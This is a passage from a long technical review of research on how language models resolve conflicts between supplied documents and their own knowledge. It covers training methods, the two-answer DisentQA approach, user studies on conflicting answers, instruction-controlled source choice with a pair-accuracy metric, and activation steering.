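| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

ReCon still scored 82.4 overall when the researchers limited it to the same number of attempts as GRPO, so the gain doesn't come from extra practice alone. On RAMDocs, a test with other sources of conflicting evidence that the model hadn't trained on, ReCon scored 58.7 and GRPO scored 53.3. CK-PLUG, which automatically adjusts the balance between the supplied text and the model's own knowledge as the model writes, scored 56.1 on ConflictBANK.

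*Parameters vs. Context* presents TRACE, another 2026 method, which trains a model on debates between models. The model in training proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a third decides when to stop. Fine-tuning then rewards the correct answers from the debate and penalises the tempting wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 87–91% with correct passages and 37–48% with wrong ones. The original model, given an ordinary retrieval prompt, scored 66–74% and 8–13% respectively.

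The scores with wrong passages are higher than the original model's closed-book accuracy of 26–32% on the same questions, so they seem to exceed the ceiling described above. This is probably because some of the passages are wrong at only one step in a chain of facts, so the other steps may help, and because the training also taught the model to finish its answers. Without that training, it might write "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom".

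A model can also judge whether to consult a second source at all. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to decide whether they could answer from memory or needed to search. Compared with a model that always searched, they searched 34–38% less and were about 2 points less accurate. Searching less saves money and exposes the model to fewer bad pages, but it doesn't help the model decide whether a page it has opened is true.

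### Where the signal comes from

All the training described above depends on an answer key. Huang and colleagues use one to choose which explanations to prefer, and ReCon uses one to choose which answers to reward. TRACE uses one to label which source was right, and drops any question where neither was right. Answer keys are easy to find for trivia, but nobody has one for most of what people upload, such as a shop's new refund policy or the minutes of a meeting.

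Once the model is in use, it has no answer key and must rely on other signs. The most obvious is its own confidence, which is a poor guide when a fact has changed since training, as in the football example. Strong expectations can override correct text in other settings too. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to contradict familiar physics, and language models kept following the familiar rules.

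A large disagreement doesn't show which source is right either, only that one of them is probably mistaken. The AdaCAD method gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran found that when the context was wrong, this weight was almost the same whether Llama's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions that Llama could answer alone, a wrong context led AdaCAD to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a plain prompt.

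Pham Van and Tran set out what a good decision would need. When the two sources give different answers, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

odds that the context is right rather than the model = prior odds × strength of the evidence.

The prior odds compare how often the context is right in such conflicts with how often the model is right, within a given product. Suppose that in a hospital's document library the text is right nine times as often as the model. Suppose also that the model is confident in its own answer, and that this much confidence is three times as likely when the model is right as when the text is. The odds are then 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1 in favour of the text. If the same question and passage came up in a web search product where the two sources are right equally often, and the model was just as confident, the odds would be 1 × 1/3,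 or 3 to 1 in favour of the model. The model should therefore follow the text in the hospital library and its own answer in web search.

This is a serious problem for the idea that the model can decide alone, because nothing in a single question and passage reveals the prior odds. Someone who knows the product has to supply them, or the system has to estimate them from experience. The calculation tells equally against a fixed order. If a share *p* of contexts is right, a fixed rule scores

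*p* × (its score on right contexts) + (1 − *p*) × (its score on wrong contexts).

Plotted against *p*, this is a straight line. A system that knows *p* can switch to whichever rule has the highest line, so it never does worse than a fixed rule and often does better.

Pham Van and Tran tested this with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question the same and changes only the facts supplied with it. None of the 13 existing methods they ran did well on both right and wrong contexts. Their own system first has the model state what it knows several times and treats facts that recur as more reliable. It then weighs the candidate answers, using a figure the user sets for how often contexts are right, and declines to answer if none is likely enough. With a Qwen3.5 model, its correct answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 45.3 per 100 questions, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

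The system did worse on unfamiliar material. On ClashEval it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the Qwen model's own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, while a plain prompt with the documents scored 11.4. A hospital or law firm with specialised documents might see the same result, because a model can't check a text well when it knows little about the subject.

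### When the user wants the document's answer

A model that always knew which source was right could still make another kind of error, by saying what is true when the user asked what the text says. Situated faithfulness and ReCon's reward both count an answer as correct if it is true of the world. If a draft names London as the capital of France and an editor asks which capital it gives, the answer should be London, but training for truth rewards the answer Paris.

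The prompts in this research tend to leave out the editor's request. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between context and knowledge, lets the model trust the context, rely on its own knowledge, or reply that neither supports an answer. All three options are ways of finding the truth, and the prompt doesn't include the option of reporting a claim that the model believes is false.

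A defender can reply that a capable model should judge the task as well as the facts, and would see that an editor checking a draft wants to know exactly what the draft says. This is reasonable when the request makes its purpose clear, but a question without context often doesn't.

Models also make this mistake when the purpose is clear, as when GPT-4o misgraded the toothache answer and when the summarising models reversed a document's health claims. Training a model to judge truth better would not fix either case, and could make such corrections more common.

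## The case for giving both answers

When a question doesn't show whether the reader wants the document's answer or the true one, a model that gives a single answer has to guess. It could instead give both answers, replying that it's London according to the text but Paris according to its own knowledge, and let the reader choose.

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued that a model should detect a conflict between the supplied text and its own knowledge, point out the part of the text that causes it, and give a separate answer from each source. They reasoned that neither source is always better, and that a disagreement about opinions may have no single right answer.

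Readers often know things about the situation that the model can't. A lawyer may know that a file is an old draft, even if nothing in the file shows it. And someone who couldn't have answered a question on their own may still be able to check two specific answers.

### How DisentQA trains a model to give two answers

DisentQA (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes T5 to write both answers in one output. The model writes the label "contextual" and the answer from the passage, then the label "parametric" and the answer from its own knowledge. The table shows the four types of training example for the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

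| Type of context | Passage | Target answer from the text | Target answer from own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Says that Ukraine borders seven countries and lists them | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | The same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | A passage about an ancient Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

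The questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real queries to Google's search engine. Neeman and colleagues used the 35% of items that had both a short answer and a passage containing it. This gave them 85,540 training examples each for factual, empty and random contexts, but only 30,653 for counterfactual contexts, because entity substitution doesn't work for every kind of answer. For testing, they paired 1,365 questions with each of the four types of context. They trained T5 models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

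DisentQA always uses the dataset's answer as the target for the second answer, whether or not the model has that answer stored. This trains the model to give an answer even when it has none stored. KAFT uses the model's own closed-book answer instead.

### Why the training needed both additions

The table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter models. The first three columns of figures cover the answer from the text, and the last shows how often the model's two answers matched when the passage was false. "Unanswerable examples" are those with empty or random contexts.

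| Output and training data | Correct on original passages | Correct on altered passages | "Unanswerable" on random passages | Same answer twice on altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, factual only (the ordinary model) | 79.3% | 66.8% | – | – |
| Two answers, factual and counterfactual | 80.4% | 76.9% | – | 92.5% |
| Two answers, factual and unanswerable | 80.2% | 64.6% | 35.6% | 99.7% |
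| Two answers, all types | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% | 18.5% |

Neither addition worked alone. Without the unanswerable examples, every training passage contained an answer, and about three quarters of the examples had the same answer for both targets. The model mostly learned to copy the passage's answer for both. Empty or random passages contain no answer to copy, which probably forced the model to find its second answer elsewhere.

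Without the counterfactual examples, the training data contained no case where the correct output was two different names. Given a random passage, the model often gave the same guess for both answers instead of writing "unanswerable". For example, it named Naomi twice as the winner of a 2018 wrestling match that Asuka won. In 176 of its 879 failures on random passages, it took an answer from the passage and gave it twice.

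The score on altered passages rose from 66.8% to 84.9% because of the training data, not the two-part format, since a model with the same training that gave only one answer scored 85.0%. The full training lowered the score on original passages by about one point, but some of this loss came from scoring errors. Of 73 questions that the ordinary model got right and the fully trained one was marked wrong on, 14 had correct answers that the scoring rejected, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte".

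### The second answer still depends on the passage

The second answer's accuracy depends on the passage, so it doesn't measure only what the model knows. It was correct 74.9% of the time with the original passage, 44.7% with the altered one, 30.2% with a random one and 31.1% with none. A separate model that Neeman and colleagues trained to answer without passages scored 27.7%.

This is partly because altered passages contain clues. One credits John Locke with the Pietà, David and scenes from Genesis on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. The model's second answer was correctly Michelangelo, but the passage had listed his works. Sometimes the model gave the false answer both times. When software replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak in a passage about psychoanalysis, both answers were "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak". Another question asked for the man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*.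 The model's "own" answer was Scott Disick with the original passage and Kanye West with the altered one. Both men were on the show, but changing the passage should not have changed an answer drawn only from the model's memory.

The second answer also depends heavily on fine-tuning. Its accuracy without a passage fell from 31.1% to 7.4% on questions whose answers had not appeared in the training set. Neeman and colleagues noted a strong tendency to repeat answers from fine-tuning, so the label "parametric" covers answers learned then as well as those T5 learned in pretraining.

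I think the most serious consequence concerns agreement.

A reader who sees "Ukraine" twice may take the second answer as independent confirmation of the first. With original passages, the fully trained model's two answers matched 93.6% of the time, but it could answer only 31.1% of the questions without a passage. Most of the matching second answers therefore probably came from the passage.

### Getting both answers from newer models

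General-purpose models can attempt the same task from a prompt. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short passage about each of 9,083 subjects, changed a name in it, and asked a question about the changed part. The prompt asked for one answer from the passage and one from the model's own knowledge. With a plain prompt, both answers were right only 3.1% of the time, because the model usually gave just one. The best prompt told the model to use only one source at a time and repeated the question between answers, which raised the figure to 56.9%. GPT-4 reached 65.6% at best. Both models are now old, but their low scores show that asking a model for both answers doesn't reliably produce them.

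Pham Van and Tran's system also gives both the context's answer and the model's own, and reports whether they conflict. The model first writes notes from its own knowledge. When the context was wrong, a Qwen3.5 model with a plain prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer without the context. With the notes, it answered 67.0% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the notes raised the figure from 12.0% to 32.2%. The prompt that requests the notes also lists the facts in the context, so the notes are not a clean record of the model's own knowledge.

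When the context was wrong, the plain prompt produced a wrong answer with no mention of a conflict 69.2% of the time. The Qwen system did so 11.1% of the time, partly because it gave fewer wrong answers. Its output included the correct answer 63.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the plain prompt.

The system also reported a conflict for 12.7% of correct contexts and 76.9% of wrong ones. If nine in ten documents in a product were correct and these rates carried over, about six in ten conflict notices would appear beside a correct document. Readers may reject these documents, or stop paying attention to the notices once they learn how often this happens.

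### What readers do with a disagreement

Pham Van and Tran did not test their system on readers. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of disagreement, and it is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with links to sources. The finding about contradictions rests on only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, but it suggests that people can notice a visible conflict and act on it.

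Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found nearly the opposite. In their experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

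Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) but also made them reject wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). These changes came from cases where the verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions. This is a bad sign for a system like DisentQA, whose second answer often repeats what the passage says. Readers might gain confidence from a meaningless agreement and do nothing about a real conflict.

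Other studies suggest that disagreement can make people more cautious without making them more accurate. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people with three AI advisers tended to switch their answers to match a consensus. When the advisers disagreed, people kept more of their correct first answers, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In *First Impressions* (2026), conflicts between an AI summary and user reviews roughly halved the odds that people judged the information sufficient, and people said they trusted the reviews more. Readers might likewise favour a document over the model's own knowledge because a document is easier to check, but this is sensible only if they check it.

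Choosing between two answers is easier with expertise, which many readers lack. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with two AI systems, in cases where at least one available answer was right. Teams did best when they could judge the suggestions from their own knowledge. When the answers conflicted, 7.2% of choices appeared random, and half of those were correct. Someone who gets two numbers from a model for a drug dose may also have to guess.

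Two answers also take longer to read and may lead people to do more research. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which covers questions about pregnancy and baby care, warns that contradictory answers on one page could delay important decisions and disadvantage people with weaker digital skills. The audit did not measure these effects. In some uses, such as when a program fills in a database field, there is no reader to choose between the answers, so the choice has to be made another way.

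### Which conflicts to report

A model could reduce the burden by reporting only the conflicts that a reader needs to see. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, studied this for conflicts between retrieved documents. They collected 458 queries with search results, and trained annotators labelled the kind of disagreement in each. The right response depends on the kind:

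- If sources hold different opinions or report contradictory research, the model should describe the debate neutrally.
- If some sources are out of date, it should give the newest answer and may mention the older ones.
- If a source is simply wrong, it should leave that source out.
- If the answers are compatible, it should combine them without presenting a debate.

By this standard, giving both answers every time is a mistake. When a query asks how many people have visited the International Space Station, presenting an old count and a new one as rival claims would confuse a reader who only needs the latest figure. Similarly, if a model's training ended before the 2026 World Cup final but it has a reliable report that Spain won, it helps the reader little by adding that Argentina is the champion according to its training data, unless it explains that the data is older.

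Models did not reliably make these distinctions. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode handled conflicting opinions properly only 36.2% of the time, often presenting only one side or heavily favouring it. When Cattan and colleagues had it identify the kind of conflict first, the figure rose to 73.3%. But its score on queries with no conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, and a common error on these queries was expressing unnecessary doubt. The best of the five models they tested identified the kind of conflict correctly 65.3% of the time. Selective reporting therefore gives part of the decision back to the model, which must judge whether to mention a conflict at all.

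## The case for an explicit instruction, and how models are trained to follow it

People often know before they ask whether they want the supplied text's answer or the model's own, so the model need not always give both and let them choose. An editor checking a draft, for example, wants the draft's answer and can say so in a few words. Minder and colleagues argue that people should be able to specify whether and how much the supplied text influences an answer, because the right amount depends on the use. A model should keep to the passage when labelling its tone, but it should discount text that is irrelevant, contains misinformation or is meant to override its built-in behaviour.

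KAFT does not train models to follow such a request, because its target answer depends only on whether the passage is relevant. Minder and colleagues add an instruction to the passage and the question, and the instruction alone determines which source the model should use.

With an explicit instruction, the model doesn't have to guess what the person wants or judge which source is true. The case for one is strong when the only doubt is about what the person wants, but weaker when the person wants the truth and can't tell which source has it. Suppose someone asks who the world football champions are, supplies a correct report that Spain won in 2026, and adds "Ignore the context". To follow the instruction, a model trained before the final should answer Argentina, which is wrong.

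### Earlier ways of steering a model towards the text

Researchers had already steered models with codes and prompts, though mostly in one direction. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) wanted a chatbot that would only pass on information from a given Wikipedia passage. They trained it on conversations between pairs of paid participants, only one of whom could see the passages. Of that person's replies, 44% were in the first person and, according to software, only 23% followed from the passage. Keeping only the faithful replies would have meant discarding most of the data.

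They kept everything and labelled each reply with three control codes, which are short markers placed in front of the model's input. The codes recorded:

- whether the reply used words such as "I" and "my";
- whether the share of its words that also occurred in the passage was high, medium or low;
- whether the passage entailed the reply, according to a separate model.

In training, the codes described the reply a person had written, and the model learned to predict that reply from the passage, the conversation and the codes. When the chatbot was in use, there was no human reply to describe, so the researchers always set the codes to their most faithful values.

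With the codes, the share of T5's replies that the passage entailed rose from 45.1% to 89.0%. The same software supplied both the codes and this score, so human ratings are better evidence. Raters scored 100 replies from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance to the conversation fell slightly, from 4.84 to 4.66. For example, when a person said they had no sense of balance and found even a bicycle hard to ride, a model with the codes replied that people also use unicycles for something like mountain biking.

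This method already had a trained control signal, and one of its codes had three levels. But Rashkin and colleagues only used the faithful end of each code. The codes also separated informative replies from small talk, rather than selecting between two rival answers to a factual question.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. One of their prompts presents the passage as somebody's statement and asks for that person's opinion. For the France question, it would read: Bob said, "The capital of France is London." What is the capital of France in Bob's opinion? They reasoned that a model can answer a factual question from memory but has to read Bob's words to find out what he thinks.

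They also tried putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, some with ordinary passages and some with counterfactual ones. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 kept its remembered answer when given an altered passage (the memorization ratio). The model could answer every question without a passage.

| Prompt | No worked examples | Ordinary examples | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
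| Adds "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Asks for Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Asks for Bob's opinion, with a written instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Ordinary examples made the model more likely to answer from memory instead of the passage. In those examples the passage agrees with the model's memory, so they don't show that the passage should take priority. Counterfactual examples had a larger effect than any change of wording. Like the control codes, these prompts only push the model towards the text, so a person who wanted the model's own answer would need a different method.

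### The controllable context sensitivity task

Minder and colleagues designed a task that requires both directions. Each item has a question *q*, a context *c* and an intent *w*, which is either to follow the context or to follow prior knowledge (their term for parametric knowledge). Let *a*(*q*, *c*) be the answer that the context supports, and *a*(*q*, ε) the answer without any context, where ε stands for empty text. The training targets are:

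*w* = follow the context: *a*(*q*, *c*)

*w* = follow prior knowledge: *a*(*q*, ε)

Every question and context appears twice in training, once with each intent. The two examples for the France question are as follows.

| Part of the example | Follow the context | Follow prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The capital of France is London. | The capital of France is London. |
| Instruction | Only listen to the context. | Ignore the context. |
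| Question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
| Target answer | London | Paris |

The pairing matters because only the instruction separates the two targets, so a model has to use it to get both right. The oddness of the passage and the model's confidence about France are the same in both cases. By contrast, *Context-DPO* always marks the passage's answer as better than the factual one. The same two answers could presumably be used to train a model to rely on either the passage or its own knowledge, if the developer added an instruction that determined which answer is better.

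The real training passages are longer than the London sentence. They come from BaseFakepedia, a dataset of paragraphs that a language model wrote to support 23 kinds of false facts, such as a country's capital or the maker of a product. One paragraph describes Bamako, the capital of Mali, as "the capital of Lima" and says it has a cathedral and a presidential palace. The prompt asks what Bamako is the capital of and requests a one-word answer. The right answer is "Lima" if the instruction is to consider only the context and "Mali" if it is to ignore it.

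All of these passages conflict with the facts, so the task never tests how a model handles an irrelevant one. If the passage is irrelevant, "Only listen to the context" could mean either that the model should say it doesn't know or that it should answer from memory. KAFT gives a definite rule for that case, unlike the two instructions in this task.

### Pair accuracy

Minder and colleagues score models by pair accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly both when told to follow the context and when told to ignore it. For *N* pairs of questions and contexts, it is

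pair accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*q*, *c*) × *I*(*q*, *c*),

where *F* is 1 if the model gives *a*(*q*, *c*) when told to follow the context, and 0 otherwise. *I* is 1 if it gives *a*(*q*, ε) when told to ignore the context, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the pairs.

A model that always follows the context answers "London" under both instructions. *F* is then 1 and *I* is 0, so their product is 0. The same happens on every question, so the model's pair accuracy is zero, although half of its individual answers are right. A model that always answers from memory also scores zero. A model that picked a source at random for each answer would score about 25% if it made no other mistakes.

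Pair accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under either instruction alone, so a score of 90% means the model was right at least 90% of the time under each. Models not trained to follow these instructions can score low even if they follow the context well. Sun and colleagues found that models told to rely only on their own knowledge still used a passage that contradicted it. Each time this produces a wrong answer, the model fails the whole pair.

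Pair accuracy doesn't distinguish between failing to follow the instruction and lacking the relevant fact. A model that ignores the passage as instructed but hasn't learned the capital of France still fails the pair. Low pair accuracy on obscure facts could therefore reflect missing knowledge, and the same model might follow the instruction on facts it has learned.

### Training on 2,048 examples

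Minder and colleagues started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples with QLoRA, a method that saves memory by compressing the original weights and training only small additions to them. They put these additions only in the attention components, which move information between words in the input. They updated the additions after every 16 examples, so one pass through the data took 128 updates.

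The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of about 90% on new questions of the same kind. Fine-tuning gave scores of 85% to 95% across the instruct versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Llama did almost as well without fine-tuning, scoring about 88% when Minder and colleagues put ten worked examples in the prompt. In a sample prompt, the Bamako paragraph appears twice in a row, once with each instruction and the matching answer, followed by a similar pair about Tehran. An operator who can't retrain a model could use the same method, though every question would need a much longer input.

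Both results suggest that Llama already had most of the ability and mainly needed to learn when to use it. DisentQA used over 280,000 examples to train older T5 models to give both answers, but that was a different task, and the models also had to learn its format. Minder and colleagues also found a one-dimensional control inside these models that works even in versions without the fine-tuning, which also suggests that much of the ability was already there.

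### Transfer to other questions and other wordings

A model could score well on questions like those it was trained on by learning a trick that works only on such questions. Minder and colleagues therefore tested the same models on two other datasets without further training. The table gives an example of each kind of question and the results for Llama.

| Dataset | Context | Question | Follow the context | Ignore the context | Fine-tuned | Ten examples in the prompt |
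|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Bamako is the capital of Lima. | What is Bamako the capital of? | Lima | Mali | About 90% | About 88% |
| One further step | France has London as its capital, and Tunis lies in that same country. | Which country does Tunis belong to? | France | Tunisia | Mild drop | Large drop |
| Arithmetic | 5 = 9 | (5 + 1)/2 = | 5 | 3 | Large drop | Large drop |

Fine-tuning's main advantage over worked examples is on questions that require a further step, at least for Llama. Mistral's scores fell much more than Llama's on both new datasets. Gemma did about as well on the two-step questions as on the single facts, and its arithmetic score was similar to Llama's. How well the skill transfers therefore seems to depend on the model, even after identical training.

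Unlike the training data, the arithmetic questions don't involve named people or places, and they require the model to read the altered number and then calculate with it. A poor score doesn't show which difference caused it.

Minder and colleagues also varied how they expressed the intent. One format was a worded instruction, such as "Ignore the context in answering the query". The other was a number, with "Context weight: 0" for the model's own knowledge and "Context weight: 1" for the context. Llama performed well when training and testing used the same format. When trained on the numbers, it also followed the worded instructions, but when trained on the worded instructions, it did poorly with the numbers. The drop was larger for Mistral and smaller for Gemma.

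The researchers think this happens because an instruct model has already learned to follow ordinary language but is unlikely to have learned what a context weight is. The numerical format is therefore the better one to train on, since the model then needs little extra training to follow the worded format.

An operator whose product has a switch can avoid the problem because the software can send the same words each time. Users who type their own requests need the training to work for more varied wording. They might write "what does the memo say?" or "never mind the attachment", and a test with two set formats doesn't show whether the training would help with those.

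The context weight is written as a number, but it works as a switch between two settings. The task has only two intents, so training never gives the model a target for "Context weight: 0.5". The right answer at that value is not obvious either, since two answers such as London and Paris have no midpoint. A middle value could mean that the model should follow the context only when it is unsure, or that it should mention both answers. A developer would have to choose one of these and build training examples for it.

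### When the answer isn't there to copy

The main limit Minder and colleagues found is that the skill generally works best when the model can copy the answer from the text. In their example, the model has to calculate (5 + 1)/2. If the context states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, a model told to follow the context only has to repeat "7". If the context states that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to replace the sum with 8 and then divide by 2 to get 4.

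Many practical questions are of this harder kind. Suppose a draft contract raises a late fee from 2% to 3%, and a lawyer asks what a client would owe on an unpaid bill. The draft gives the new rate, but the model has to calculate the amount owed. A model that follows "Only listen to the context" for the rate might still revert to the usual 2% partway through the calculation, and these experiments give little reason to think it wouldn't.

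Some requests also need both the supplied text and the model's own knowledge. Minder and colleagues motivate their work with an example in which the user asks for criticisms of a newspaper article's argument. This request needs a more flexible instruction than the two they trained models to follow. "Ignore the context" would rule out the argument the model has to criticise, and "Only listen to the context" would rule out objections missing from the article, which may be the best ones. They suggest future work on datasets that combine the two sources and on models that decide for themselves when to use the context.

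### Later training with instructions and labels

*When Context Misleads* (2026) later used the same kind of pair, changing only the instruction while keeping the question and context fixed. Its "strict" mode tells the model to answer from the context. Its "truth" mode warns that the context may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer if the context conflicts with world knowledge. Unlike "Ignore the context", this mode lets the model use a passage that does not conflict with world knowledge. However, the method operates while the model generates its answer and does not train the model on the two instructions.

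*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains with a written instruction about sources. Each prompt in its reading tests includes an instruction to rely solely on the context, "even if it appears incorrect or implausible". The method then asks yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, such as whether the context supports it, and turns the probability of "yes" into a reward. Because the instruction always favours the text, a model could earn the full reward by following every passage and ignoring the instruction. Only a test with the opposite instruction, such as pair accuracy, would reveal this.

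Other training pairs vary the context and keep the request the same. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) matches each question with one passage that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. If the passage is sufficient, a correct answer earns the highest reward, and even a wrong answer earns more than declining to answer. If the passage is insufficient, the model is rewarded for declining and penalized for answering. This covers the case missing from the controllable context sensitivity task, where the text doesn't contain an answer. A developer could combine the two kinds of pair to train a model to follow "Only listen to the context" strictly.

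The trained method closest to graded control attaches credibility labels to documents. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that stating each document's credibility in the prompt had little effect, even on ChatGPT. The researchers therefore built about 15,000 training examples in which every document has a credibility label, and trained models to weigh the documents accordingly. Some labels have three levels (high, medium and low), which comes close to the longer ranking of sources that Li and colleagues proposed for KAFT. But these three-level labels were based on how well a document matched the question. A well-matched document can still be false, so a model trained this way may learn to trust relevance more than reliability.

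A credibility label also differs from an instruction because it gives the model information about the document but leaves the decision to the model. The same is true of the figure that users set in Pham Van and Tran's system for how often contexts are right. Either could help someone who wants the truth, but not the editor who needs to know what an unreliable draft says, because a low credibility label would push the model away from the answer she asked for.

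Instructions can also set an order of preference. One prompt in *FutureBench* instructs the model to trust its own knowledge if the context contradicts it, to use the context cautiously if it knows nothing about the topic, and to reply that the answer is unsupported if neither source is enough. This rule puts memory first, and an operator could just as easily write one that puts the text first. Training a model to follow either order on request would take more than the two kinds of example in the France table. The training data would need cases where the context agrees with the model's memory, contradicts it, is irrelevant or is missing, with a target answer for each order. It would also need some questions that the model can't answer from memory.

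## Numerical controls in the model's activations and output probabilities

An instruction such as "Ignore the context" works only if the model interprets it correctly. Another option is to leave the prompt alone and change the calculation that turns it into an answer. Whoever runs the model sets a number, which software uses to push the answer towards the context or towards the model's own knowledge. By contrast, the "Context weight: 1" in the previous section was text that the model processed like the rest of the prompt.

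A numerical control can take effect at two points. A model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of values, called activations, for every token. Activation steering changes these values while the model runs. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a probability. Decoding methods change these probabilities just before software picks the next token.

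In *Parameters vs. Context*, Bi, Liu and colleagues argue that a system should rely on retrieved text when its model is out of date or its documents are of professional quality, and on the model's own knowledge when the documents are noisy or possibly hostile. With a numerical control, an operator could use the same model for both kinds of product and change only the setting.

### Finding where the model represents the instruction

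Minder and colleagues reasoned that a model answering one of their paired questions has to find the context's answer, find its own answer and choose between them. They looked for where the model makes this choice by swapping activations between two prompts that differ only in the instruction.

For the France question, the researchers copied activations from the "Ignore the context" run into the "Only listen to the context" run. They copied only the outputs of the attention components at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. If the second run then answered Paris instead of London, the copied activations must have carried whatever changed the answer.

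They did this in the version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to follow the two instructions. Swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16, out of 32 layers, was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

This result could mean that the swapped activations carry the instruction, or that they carry the answer itself. To find out which, the researchers estimated how probable each answer was at each layer. When they switched the model to the context, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. If the swap had inserted the word "London", that word should have become probable earlier. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to carry the choice of source, and later layers fetch the matching answer.

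Two more kinds of swap showed where the model brings in the answer. In one, both prompts said to ignore the context but asked about different countries, so a successful swap changed the answer from Rome to Paris. In the other, both prompts said to use the context, but the contexts named different cities. Layer 24 was important in both cases. The researchers suggest that this layer loads either the remembered answer or the context's answer, depending on the choice made earlier.

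### Setting one value at layer 16

In this model, the activation for a single token at layer 16 is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction in that space that encodes the choice of source. They kept the model's weights fixed and swapped only the value along a candidate direction between paired prompts. They then adjusted the direction until the swap reliably produced the other prompt's answer.

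Once they had the direction, they no longer needed a second prompt. Let *h* be the activation and *u* the direction, scaled to length 1. The current value along the direction is *u* · *h*, and the control replaces it with a chosen number *c*:

*h′* = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *c* *u*.

If *u* lined up with the first of the 4,096 numbers, this formula would replace that number with *c* and leave the rest unchanged. For Llama, the researchers set *c* to 6 to favor the context and −6 to favor the model's own knowledge, because these values worked well on a separate set of questions.

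The researchers tested the control on prompts with no instruction about sources. Without the control, the two prompts in each pair would be identical and the model would give the same answer to both, so its pair accuracy would be zero. With the control, the fine-tuned model reached 83%, compared with 95% when it had the worded instruction instead. The standard instruct version of Llama, which had no training on the task, reached 73% with the control, far higher than its score with the worded instruction.

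The control didn't work in every version of the model. The base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions, scored 0% with no worked examples in the prompt, but with ten it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The control can select a source, but the model must still be able to answer in the expected form. The control also had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned base model, whose weights had probably moved furthest from those of the model where the researchers found the direction.

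The values apply only within one model family. For Mistral, the signs are reversed, so −5 selects the context and 5 selects the model's own knowledge. For Gemma, 150 selects the context and −100 selects the model's own knowledge. An operator who switched models would need to find a new direction and choose new values.

### Whether an unedited model uses the same direction

A control can change a model's choice even if the model doesn't normally use that mechanism to choose. Minder and colleagues have some evidence that their direction plays a part in normal operation. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy had a correlation of 0.908 with the gap between the values that the two worded instructions produced along the direction. Versions that followed the instructions better therefore tended to have a larger gap, even without intervention.

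Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested the question more directly. They found directions for the context's authority using prompts in which the context and the model's knowledge agreed. In prompts where the two conflicted, they then swapped the values along these directions between matched prompts with high and low authority. Because these values occurred naturally, the swap avoided pushing the model to a value it might never reach by itself. Across Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, it reproduced 30% to 68% of the shift in source choice that the change in authority caused, while matched control swaps reproduced almost none.

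These directions therefore partly determine the choice, at least when authority is what changes. But about a third to 70% of the shift must depend on something else, so a single direction is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

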